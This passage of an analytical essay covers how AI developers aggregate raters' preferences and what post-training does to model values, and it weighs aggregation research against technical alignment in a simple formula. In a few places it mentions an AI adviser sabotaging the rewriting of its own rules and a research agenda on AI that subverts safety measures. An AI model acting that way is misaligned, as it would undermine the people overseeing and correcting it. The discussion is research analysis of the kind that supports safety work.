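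Gabriel concludes only that such an influence "seems possible". He grants that compatibility with many values may be a good design principle, but argues that researchers may have to aim for it deliberately.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide some experimental support. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. The models exaggerated the imbalance, so a 70% share of the training answers produced more than 70% agreement with that group.

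The size of the exaggeration depended more on the training methods than on the model or the groups. It was smallest when DPO came before GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's own answers, and much larger when GRPO came first. Two developers with the same data and methods could therefore get models with different values if they applied the methods in different orders. This result is narrower than Gabriel's claim because it doesn't show that some values can't be trained into a model.

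### What pooled comparisons leave out

Even a perfect training method can't use information that nobody collected. Suppose the developer in the satire example asks raters to compare two replies at a time, and keeps only the totals. Two quite different groups of a hundred raters could produce the same totals:

| Ranking | Original raters | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 |
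| B, C, A | 25 | 25 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 35 | 15 |

| Total or rule | Original raters | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 40 | 40 |
| Prefer A to C | 40 | 40 |
| Prefer B to C | 65 | 65 |
| Borda winner | B | B |
| Plurality winner | A | B |
| Instant-runoff winner | C | B |

The full satire (A) is the first choice of 40 of the original raters and 20 in the other group, but the totals don't record this. With the totals alone, the developer could later switch from Borda to Copeland, but not to plurality or instant runoff. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) notes that instant runoff can't be computed from such totals, and *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) notes the same about random dictatorship, which requires each person's first choice. A random dictatorship would select the full satire 40% of the time with the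 original raters and 20% with the others.

Perhaps few people want plurality voting for chatbots anyway. Losing information about how firmly people hold their views seems more serious. B's 60–40 win over A could come from firm preferences on both sides, from a hundred people who all waver but lean slightly towards B, or from 20 who prefer B and 80 who have no preference and toss a coin. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects.

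A developer might offer different versions of the chatbot to people with firm preferences, treat other raters' wavering as noise, and ask a better question if most raters had no view.

Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers could tell the three cases apart by letting raters decline to choose and by asking some raters the same question twice. In all three cases, two different raters will disagree about A and B 48% of the time. A rater asked twice will never change their answer if raters' preferences are firm, but will change it 48% of the time if all hundred are wavering in the same way. The gap between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves measures how much of the disagreement is persistent.

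Collecting comparisons anonymously also rules out some later uses of the data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that such data can't be used to determine which reply gives users the highest average utility. The result of ordinary training also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. In one of their examples, increasing a third reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, and no amount of data from the same source would correct this.

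### What would new data cost?

Developers can ask people again, which would take little effort in a simple case. A rater can rank three replies with at most three comparisons, although ranking ten by comparing every pair would take 45.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting the extra answers for only a small part of the data. In their simulations, each question had 512 ordinary comparisons and at most 64 extra answers of each type. Repeated questions and the option to decline were enough to identify the right response reliably only when combined.

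Their formal guarantee requires far more repeated pairs. With the margins used in the simulations, it takes about 9,000 to be 95% sure of the right response to a single question. Guarantees of this kind are conservative, so a developer would probably need fewer. But the simulations involved no real raters, who might remember their first answer and repeat it, making a guess look like a firm opinion.

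When the goal is average utility, Shirali and colleagues find that a modest improvement requires only a second answer from each rater. A complete solution is harder. If every type of user judges every item, a correct version of DPO-style training exists, but it can learn only from items on which all types agree. Using the rest of the data would mean training a separate scoring model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

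New data also can't show what people wanted before they used the systems. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect the AI systems people encounter first to shape what they think AI should do. If a generation grows up with chatbots that write only mild satire, a survey in ten years may find that nearly everyone prefers it. That preference would be real, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that the developer's original choice was right, since that choice may have helped create the preference.

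Postponing the choice of an aggregation rule loses information, but developers could avoid most of the loss. They could give raters pseudonyms, have some of them rank whole sets of replies, repeat some questions and let people decline to choose. Pseudonyms alone wouldn't help much if each rater compared only one pair. Developers could do all this before choosing a rule, though someone would have to know what information the candidate rules need.

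### How long does the research take?

Critch argues for preparing techniques before governments demand them. He thinks companies can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible, perhaps sincerely, when the technique is ten years of research away than when it is one year away.

The delay for preference aggregation may be closer to one year than ten if the demand is modest. Some aggregation rules are centuries old, and Sana and colleagues have already trained small models on the choices of a panel selected by lottery. Researchers know much less about whether an organised minority could capture such a panel, or whether the losing side would accept its decisions.

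Future AI seems likely to do the remaining research on theorems and software much faster, which could be a reason to wait, but it seems less likely to speed up trials that involve people as much. For example, a parliament that wants to know whether citizens still trust a procedure after two elections can't find out until both have taken place.

A long lead time isn't always a reason to start now. Critch was preparing for demands he expected over the following 10 to 30 years. Someone who expects AI to transform society within three years has little reason to begin a ten-year programme on aggregation, unless its early results would be useful on their own.

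### Do early choices last?

Companies present their current rules as provisional. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, OpenAI writes its Model Spec for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic says its constitution will probably change in important ways. Forethought nonetheless expects current behaviour to influence much more capable models, for four reasons:

- New models learn from text that older models wrote.
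- A company has to renegotiate any large change with many departments, and it knows the faults of its current rules better than those of a replacement.
- Users become attached to familiar behaviour, and other companies build software that relies on it.
- The public may notice and resist a departure from a standard it has come to expect.

GPT-4o is the clearest case of user attachment. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 13*, from a course on training language models, that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within about 24 hours because of the backlash. The company moved to retire it in February 2026, despite further protests. Users delayed the change by about six months but didn't prevent it.

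There is also evidence that models inherit values through training data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' answers on topics such as immigration changed during training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. When these came from real users' conversations with chatbots, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers on immigration, and most of the change happened in the first tenth of the training. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which had written the replies and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, models built by other organisations picked up a tendency of one OpenAI model.

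The next stage, training on preferred and rejected replies, usually changed these values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely, which seems fairly large. They attribute the generally small effect to preferred and rejected replies expressing nearly the same values. When they used pairs whose values differed more, preference training could change a model's values.

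A fair aggregation rule added later might combine raters' choices perfectly and still hardly affect the model's values, because the raters were choosing between two versions of the same opinion.

Liu and colleagues found that values can pass between models even when the training data contain no opinions. They trained smaller models on a larger model's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The smaller models picked up some of the larger model's political, religious or educational leaning in every combination tested.

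Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the leanings in eleven versions of one model, whose agreement with Democrats initially ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could restore an even balance in all eleven. DPO kept more of the original leaning, so the most partisan versions needed data that clearly favoured the other party. When the training included GRPO, no mixture of data could restore the balance in some versions.

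Even a successful reversal may be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues took models that agreed with Democrats and trained them further on Republican answers. After three earlier stages of training, models that had leaned Democratic throughout changed 28% of their Democratic answers, while those that had originally leaned Republican changed 83%. After two earlier stages, the figures were 26% and 37%. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a large company could retrain its models more thoroughly. The results suggest that an early choice can usually be reversed, but only with the right method and some care.

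MacAskill and Davidson consider a different objection, that competition between companies and instructions from users will erase the effects of most early choices. They accept that these pressures narrow the range of possible behaviour. But they point out that markets do little to shape how AI systems behave in rare events such as a constitutional crisis, when the behaviour may matter most. They also think the public could settle on seeing AI either as a pure instrument or as something with ethical commitments of its own. The argument about rare events is convincing, but the one about public expectations, though plausible, is a forecast.

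### The cost of choosing too early

If early choices are hard to reverse, any mistakes in them will be too. The parliamentary model for coherent extrapolated volition had a flaw that Yudkowsky acknowledged only in 2023, and Gölz and colleagues published their worst-case results about ordinary training in 2025. A treaty that fixed either method in 2020 would have locked in a problem its drafters didn't know about.

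Forethought has a similar worry about writing rules to suit every future. It names honesty and impartiality as plausible candidates but finds few others. Even a willingness to accept correction could be harmful if the people giving the corrections were trying to seize power.

It instead proposes making later changes easier, which it calls building "transition infrastructure". A company would write alternative rules in advance, prepare the training data and tests for them, and try them on internal models. For preference aggregation, this could mean training a few small models under different rules and keeping complete rankings from a sample of raters. The company would then know what a change involved before it had to make one.

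Such preparation would be most useful if progress became very fast. Forethought imagines two or three months in which each generation of AI designs a better one and capability doubles every week. The supervisors would have many urgent decisions to make and might keep the existing rules just because they seemed safe. Postponing the choice would then mean giving a far more powerful system its predecessors' rules. Forethought acknowledges that people disagree about how likely such a period is.

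### Asking future AI to settle the matter

Some people who want to defer the choice hope AI advisers will help humanity make it after a period of reflection. Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that AI would make rewriting the rules easy during rapid progress. AI systems may remain better at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a model more capable, than at deciding what a model should value. And if people suspected an AI was working against them, asking it to rewrite the rules would give it an excellent opportunity for sabotage.

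The adviser's recommendation could also reflect its own training. Suppose a developer trains a model on raters' choices using the Borda count, then asks it which aggregation rule to use for its successor. If it recommends the Borda count, it may have found a good argument, or it may be repeating the preferences of the people who trained it. Asking five other models would help only if they were independent. If all five had learned from the same earlier model, Liu and colleagues' results suggest they could share its leanings, even if none of them had been trained on any political opinions.

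People could still check part of the advice. If an AI claims that a rule can't be manipulated in a certain way, mathematicians can examine the proof regardless of who wrote it. But a proof can't settle how to weigh a minority's strong preference against a majority's mild one, as in the case of the students who needed grant information.

They could keep some independence by writing down test cases before they ask. They could do this without agreeing on a rule, as long as they agreed on some results that no acceptable rule should produce, such as letting 1% of people extort the other 99% by threatening them with hell. The list would be incomplete, since people had discussed the parliamentary model for years before Cederborg thought of the extortion case.

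## How each view ranks research priorities

Two people can agree that AI might kill everyone, agree that it might put a small group in charge of everyone else, and still disagree about which problem a new researcher should work on. In a comment on Critch's 2020 post, Vanessa Kosoy set out what such a disagreement depends on. She distinguished progress in AI's capability, progress in aligning one system with one user, and progress in aligning all systems together with society. She then described three possible outcomes:

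- *AI serves no one.* Single-system alignment doesn't keep up with capability, and the future contains virtually nothing that people value.
- *AI serves a few.* Single-system alignment keeps up, but alignment with society doesn't. A minority gains absolute power and creates an extremely unequal future. Wars between factions are also possible.
- *AI serves everyone.* Both kinds of alignment keep up, and the future is good for humanity as a whole.

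Kosoy thought that AI serving a few was arguably better than AI serving no one, though she could imagine cases in which it would be worse. On her account, the right research priority depends on four considerations:

- *Default pace*: how far each kind of alignment will get without extra effort. If companies will align single systems in time anyway, additional researchers should work on society.
- *Difficulty*: how much work each kind needs. If aligning AI with society becomes easy once people can align single systems, the single systems deserve the effort.
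- *Dependence*: whether one kind of progress is impossible until the other reaches some milestone.
- *Badness*: how bad it would be to live under the few without being one of them.

Critch concluded that most of the extra effort should go into society-wide problems. Kosoy was less convinced and asked for more detailed arguments about these four points. She also noted that some people had used the dependence argument against doing any alignment work until AI became more capable. That is a reason for caution about using it against work on aggregation.

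### What a small improvement is worth

A simple formula can combine these considerations. It is only an illustration, and Kosoy did not propose it. Let *a* be the chance that AI serves no one. Let *q* be the chance that it serves only a few, if people avoid the first outcome. Let *b* be how bad it is for AI to serve a few, on a scale where 0 is as good as AI serving everyone and 1 is as bad as AI serving no one. Then:

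expected loss = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q* × *b*

Technical research lowers *a*. A small decrease in *a* reduces the expected loss by (1 − *qb*) times that decrease, which is slightly less than the full amount because a world that avoids the first outcome may still end up with AI that serves only a few people. Research on aggregation, if it works, lowers *q*. A small decrease in *q* reduces the expected loss by (1 − *a*) × *b* times that decrease, where the factor (1 − *a*) reflects that this research doesn't help in worlds where AI serves no one.

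Default pace determines the starting values of *a* and *q*. Difficulty and dependence determine how much one unit of effort lowers them, and *b* is badness. The table assumes that *q* is 0.3 and that one unit of technical effort lowers *a* by 0.01. "Step in *q*" is how much one unit of effort on aggregation would lower *q*.

| *a* | *b* | Step in *q* | Saved by technical effort | Saved by aggregation effort |
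|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0073 | 0.0081 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0073 | 0.0405 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0073 | 0.0045 |

In the top row, technical work is worth about twice as much as work on aggregation. Raising *a* to 0.9 makes technical work worth 17 times as much, only because aggregation then matters in one world out of ten instead of nine out of ten. The value of a technical step stays the same.

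When *a* is 0.1 again and *b* is 0.9, aggregation ranks barely ahead. If aggregation is also so neglected that the same effort achieves five times as much, it ranks far ahead. But when *a* is 0.9, aggregation does not rank ahead even with *b* at 0.9 and the fivefold advantage from neglect.

When the steps are equal and *b* is at most 1, aggregation can rank higher only if *q* is larger than *a*. So someone who thinks the chance that AI serves no one is at least as high as the chance that, if it serves anyone, it serves a few can favour aggregation only by claiming that the same effort achieves more there.

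### Where the four views fit

Yudkowsky and Soares put *a* close to 1. If *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.5, lowering *q* by 0.01 reduces the formula's result by only 0.0001. The formula can also represent their argument that the target question encourages a race. If discussing whose values an AI should have raised *a* by 0.0002, it would increase the result by 0.00017 and so do more harm than good.

They rank a ban on building superintelligence first, technical research second and aggregation a distant third, although the formula seems to favour technical research on their view. They doubt that any realistic amount of research would lower *a* in time, so the reduction they expect from it is close to zero. A ban avoids the gamble altogether.

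Christiano guesses that alignment failure makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.1 or 0.2. That puts him near the top row of the table, where a step in *q* is worth about half as much as a step in *a*. He still ranks aggregation research well below alignment, for two reasons not shown in the table.

Timing could reduce the value of starting aggregation research now. If people could make four-fifths of the progress just as well after they had aligned single systems, starting now would save 0.0009 instead of 0.0045. Researchers can't postpone technical research in the same way, because it has to succeed before dangerous systems exist. The size of this reduction depends on whether society will still have the time and freedom to choose, and Christiano himself thinks the time may be short.

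The other is that better aggregation rules are only one way of lowering *q*. Laws, courts, audits and controls on access to AI may do more, and Christiano favours work on institutions. If a step in *q* requires five units of institutional work for every unit of work on aggregation rules, the rules account for only part of that step. This correction could cancel the fivefold advantage from neglect.

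Critch's concern doesn't fit Kosoy's outcomes very well. Christiano suspected that Critch was mainly worried about failures in which no one gets what they want, and Critch's later story of the production web, which ends in extinction, supports this. The formula can include these failures if *q* also covers the chance of one and *b* is 1. With *a* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.3, a technical step then saves 0.0070 and a step in *q* saves 0.0090.

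That is too small a difference to explain why Critch gave preference learning a 1 and computational social choice a 7. His ranking depends more heavily on his other claim, that technical progress hastens the release of powerful systems. On the same values, a technical step that also raised *q* by about 0.008 would save nothing.

People who think the choice of target already distributes power may not want to use the formula at all, because it scores the distant future and they object to something happening now. Under the formula, Abiri's benevolent but unauthorised AI would count as a complete success. One could add a term for the harm that unjustified rules do each year, and this harm wouldn't shrink as *a* grew.

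But some of them would say that developers owe the public a justification regardless of where an extra researcher would do the most good. A company that cheats its customers should stop, even if fighting malaria would save more lives. This seems right, and it explains why the fourth view is hard to refute with estimates of risk. It also makes the view less useful to a foundation with one grant to give, because the foundation can't work out what to fund from a duty that falls on developers.

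### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats changes in *a* and *q* as independent, though each kind of work may help or hinder the other. Better control of individual systems would make it easier to build one that carries out a collective decision. It would also make it easier for a minority to build one that obeys only its members, which raises *q*.

It also assumes that everyone agrees about *b*. Kosoy noted that people gambling on joining the elite might not prefer the outcome in which AI serves everyone. Another commenter argued that the few might share, because people value their first million much more than their thousandth, so groups racing to build AI could all gain from an understanding that the winner will leave something for the losers. The commenter thought this might work without an explicit deal if the winner could work out what each loser would have done after winning.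 Kosoy replied that nobody understands such bargaining well enough to rely on it. She added that people such as small donors help an AI project but could never have won the race themselves, so they would have nothing to bargain with.

If the commenter is right, *b* could be quite low. It could also be greater than 1. In Cederborg's example, a minority wants to create a hell for everyone else, which would be worse than extinction for nearly everybody. If *q* were 0.6 and *b* were 2, then 1 − *qb* would be −0.2, and making single systems easier to align would do harm on average. Few people in this debate seem to hold such a view, but the usual case for technical research does assume that whoever ends up controlling aligned AI will be at least tolerable.

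Asking researchers to rank their priorities would hide most of these differences. Someone who ranks aggregation low might have a high *a*, a low *b*, or no faith in voting theory. It would be more informative to ask researchers for each value separately, and for how far ten more researchers could move it. Their answers might also show that some of them share the same priorities for unrelated reasons.

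### How many people work on each

The neglect of aggregation is easier to check than its importance. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical AI safety field grew from 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600, and that non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same.) These totals don't show how many people work on aggregation, which could fall into either category. One reader thought the totals significantly underestimated the field because dozens of organisations were missing, and the author agreed to add those the reader had named.

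Non-technical work has grown much faster than alignment research, though from a smaller base. This matters for Christiano's position because improving institutions may be the best way to lower *q*.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a finer breakdown, sorting a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas and estimating the staff for most of them. The agenda closest to preference aggregation is "Aligned to who?", which covers technical ways to take the plurality of human values, cultures and communities seriously. It appears in "Multi-agent first", a section new in this edition.

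| Agenda | What researchers try to do | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs | Over 500 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and replies while a model is in use | Over 100 |
| Data quality for alignment | Make people's judgments a more reliable basis for training | 20–50 |
| Control | Get useful work from AI that may be trying to subvert safety measures | 5–50 |
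| Theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs | Predict, test and audit how systems interact | 20–25 |
| Aligned to who? | Make alignment reflect many people's values | 5–15 |

The six agendas in the multi-agent section add up to between 40 and 65 people. The actual number may be lower, because Arb Research can list the same person under several agendas, and it names Critch under three of these six.

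So iterative alignment has at least 33 times as many people as "Aligned to who?", and perhaps more than 100 times. This comparison is rough, because Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda and doesn't explain how it reached its staffing figures. Someone from AE Studio also found that the three papers listed under the company's agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work.

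The heading "Aligned to who?" covers more than preference aggregation. Its nine listed outputs include an index of AI companies' power, a paper on political neutrality and another on how humanity might gradually lose influence. None of their titles mentions a voting rule or social choice, so the number of people studying aggregation rules under this heading could be well below 15.

The review puts other work on aggregation under different headings. It lists Gölz and colleagues' paper on the distortion of standard training as a critique of iterative alignment. Its heading for mathematical guarantees includes a paper on whether one training method can learn diverse human values. The review's search covered papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", so a paper on voting theory that uses none of these terms would probably appear only if its author was among the roughly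 120 researchers whose work Arb Research tracked. The review also leaves out policy and legislation, which excludes most of what Christiano and Abiri recommend.

The people working on iterative alignment include training teams at AI companies, whose usual methods already contain an aggregation rule, so in that sense far more people use preference aggregation than study it.

### Does a small field mean high returns?

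Each new researcher may achieve more in a field that has fewer people. For example, suppose that ten more people would double the research on aggregation rules and lower *q* by 0.01, while 500 more people would double the research on iterative alignment and lower *a* by 0.05. Doubling iterative alignment research would achieve five times as much, but each person added to aggregation research would achieve ten times as much as one added to iterative alignment.

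But the staffing figures are no reason to think that ten more people would lower *q* by 0.01. If those in power would ignore the methods these people developed, as Christiano suspected, the reduction would be close to zero, and the field's small size would be justified.

Arb Research names funders for most agendas but doesn't total the public figures, so funding is hard to compare. For "Aligned to who?" it names the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Google DeepMind and "CAIF", apparently the Cooperative AI Foundation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds a large share of the agendas in the review and paid for the review itself. Of the six multi-agent agendas, the review lists it as a funder of only one, tools for aligning multiple AIs.

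In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for $40 million in technical safety grants across 21 research areas. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year (a guess), doubling "Aligned to who?" would cost $1 million to $3 million a year. A large funder could easily afford this, so lack of money in the field as a whole probably doesn't explain why the agenda is small. Funders may doubt that the work would help, may not regard it as safety research, or may receive few good applications.

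*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that the boundaries of a field affect which topics get priority and which researchers politicians listen to. It therefore matters if funders don't see work on preference aggregation as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that funders and governments should judge each project on its merits. In practice, they argue, people often treat some of this research as marginal to safety, including work on distortions of democracy and on private concentrations of power.

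Those two harms are close to Kosoy's outcome in which AI serves a few. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, the field's usual boundary includes research on *a* in her scheme but excludes some research on *q*. People could then rank aggregation low without having compared the two.

However, their broader definition doesn't clearly include all work on aggregation. A project to stop a college-advice chatbot from neglecting poorer students aims to reduce a harm, but one to find the fairest way of combining opinions about satire may not address any particular harm. Even when two projects both count as safety research, someone still has to compare their merits using estimates like those in the formula.

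### Two communities that rarely publish together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 that were mainly about safety or ethics. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both.

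They found that 83.1% of co-author links were between people from the same community. If two communities of equal size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%. The gap remained statistically significant when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network.

The divide is real, but the overall percentage may exaggerate it. In the core group of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The calculation seems either to leave these authors out or to assign each of them to a side, because the overall figure fits the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly if every author counted belongs to one side or the other.

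Two other results are weaker than they first appear:

- The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way co-authorship networks are built, in which a few people write with very many others.
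- Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But the figure for pairs of *ethics* researchers is lower still, at 15.0%.

This study doesn't count aggregation as a topic, and its keyword lists include no terms for preference aggregation, social choice or voting. A paper on combining raters' choices could still qualify because "human feedback" is a safety keyword, while a paper on letting the public shape a chatbot's rules might match "participatory AI", an ethics keyword. The study could therefore class two researchers working on the same problem differently, one under safety and the other under ethics. Its twelve conferences also don't include those on economics and computation or on multi-agent systems, where researchers publish much of the work on voting rules.

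The study measures co-authorship, so it can't show whether people read or cite one another's work. Preference aggregation may depend more on reading and citation than on co-authorship, since an alignment researcher can look up the Borda count without writing a paper with a voting theorist.

### Do the two kinds of work compete?

If technical alignment and preference aggregation need different people, it may hardly matter which is more valuable per unit of effort. A voting theorist who can't do interpretability research doesn't deprive that field of a researcher by working on aggregation. Shah and Critch agree that personal interest is important, which also supports this view.

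The formula shows how large a difference in ability or interest would have to be to justify working on aggregation instead. In the top row of the table, where *a* is 0.1, technical work is worth 1.9 times as much per unit, so aggregation is the better choice for anyone who would be more than 1.9 times as productive on it. Many voting theorists would easily exceed this threshold, as would some philosophers and lawyers. When *a* is 0.9, the threshold rises to 17. Someone with no aptitude for machine learning may still do better on aggregation, but a student who has not yet specialised would have a strong reason to choose technical work.

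The co-authorship data give this argument only limited support. People who rarely write papers together may have different skills, or they may attend different conferences. If half the core authors really have published in both areas, many of them could presumably move from one to the other. Research on aggregation in language models also needs people who can train those models, and technical alignment needs the same people.

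Some other resources are easier to move between fields. A foundation can give its next million dollars to either field, and a company can use the same computers to run a new test of deception or to compare two voting rules. Political attention may be the scarcest resource. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is about what world leaders discuss, so it would still apply if no alignment researcher changed topic.

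But both fields could draw on the much larger resources that AI companies devote to other work. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. A company could expand both fields by moving 1% of its staff to them from work on making its models more capable. Someone who argues that aggregation takes researchers away from alignment should explain why it wouldn't take them from capabilities work instead.

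The two kinds of work could also interfere with each other even if they shared no people or money. Because ideals of alignment can conflict in this way, Jha and colleagues propose separate reviewer pools and conferences for them. Roytburg and Miller instead recommend joint conference tracks, papers co-written by technical and social scientists, and mixed review panels.

Separate reviewers seem reasonable for most topics, since a specialist in deceptive AI may be a poor judge of a study of hiring bias. Preference aggregation is a harder case because Jha and colleagues' three ideals don't clearly include it. Reviewers who worry about AI takeover may see a paper on voting rules as irrelevant to survival, and those who worry about social harm may find it too abstract. A mixed panel would also disagree, but it would probably include someone who understood the paper's purpose.
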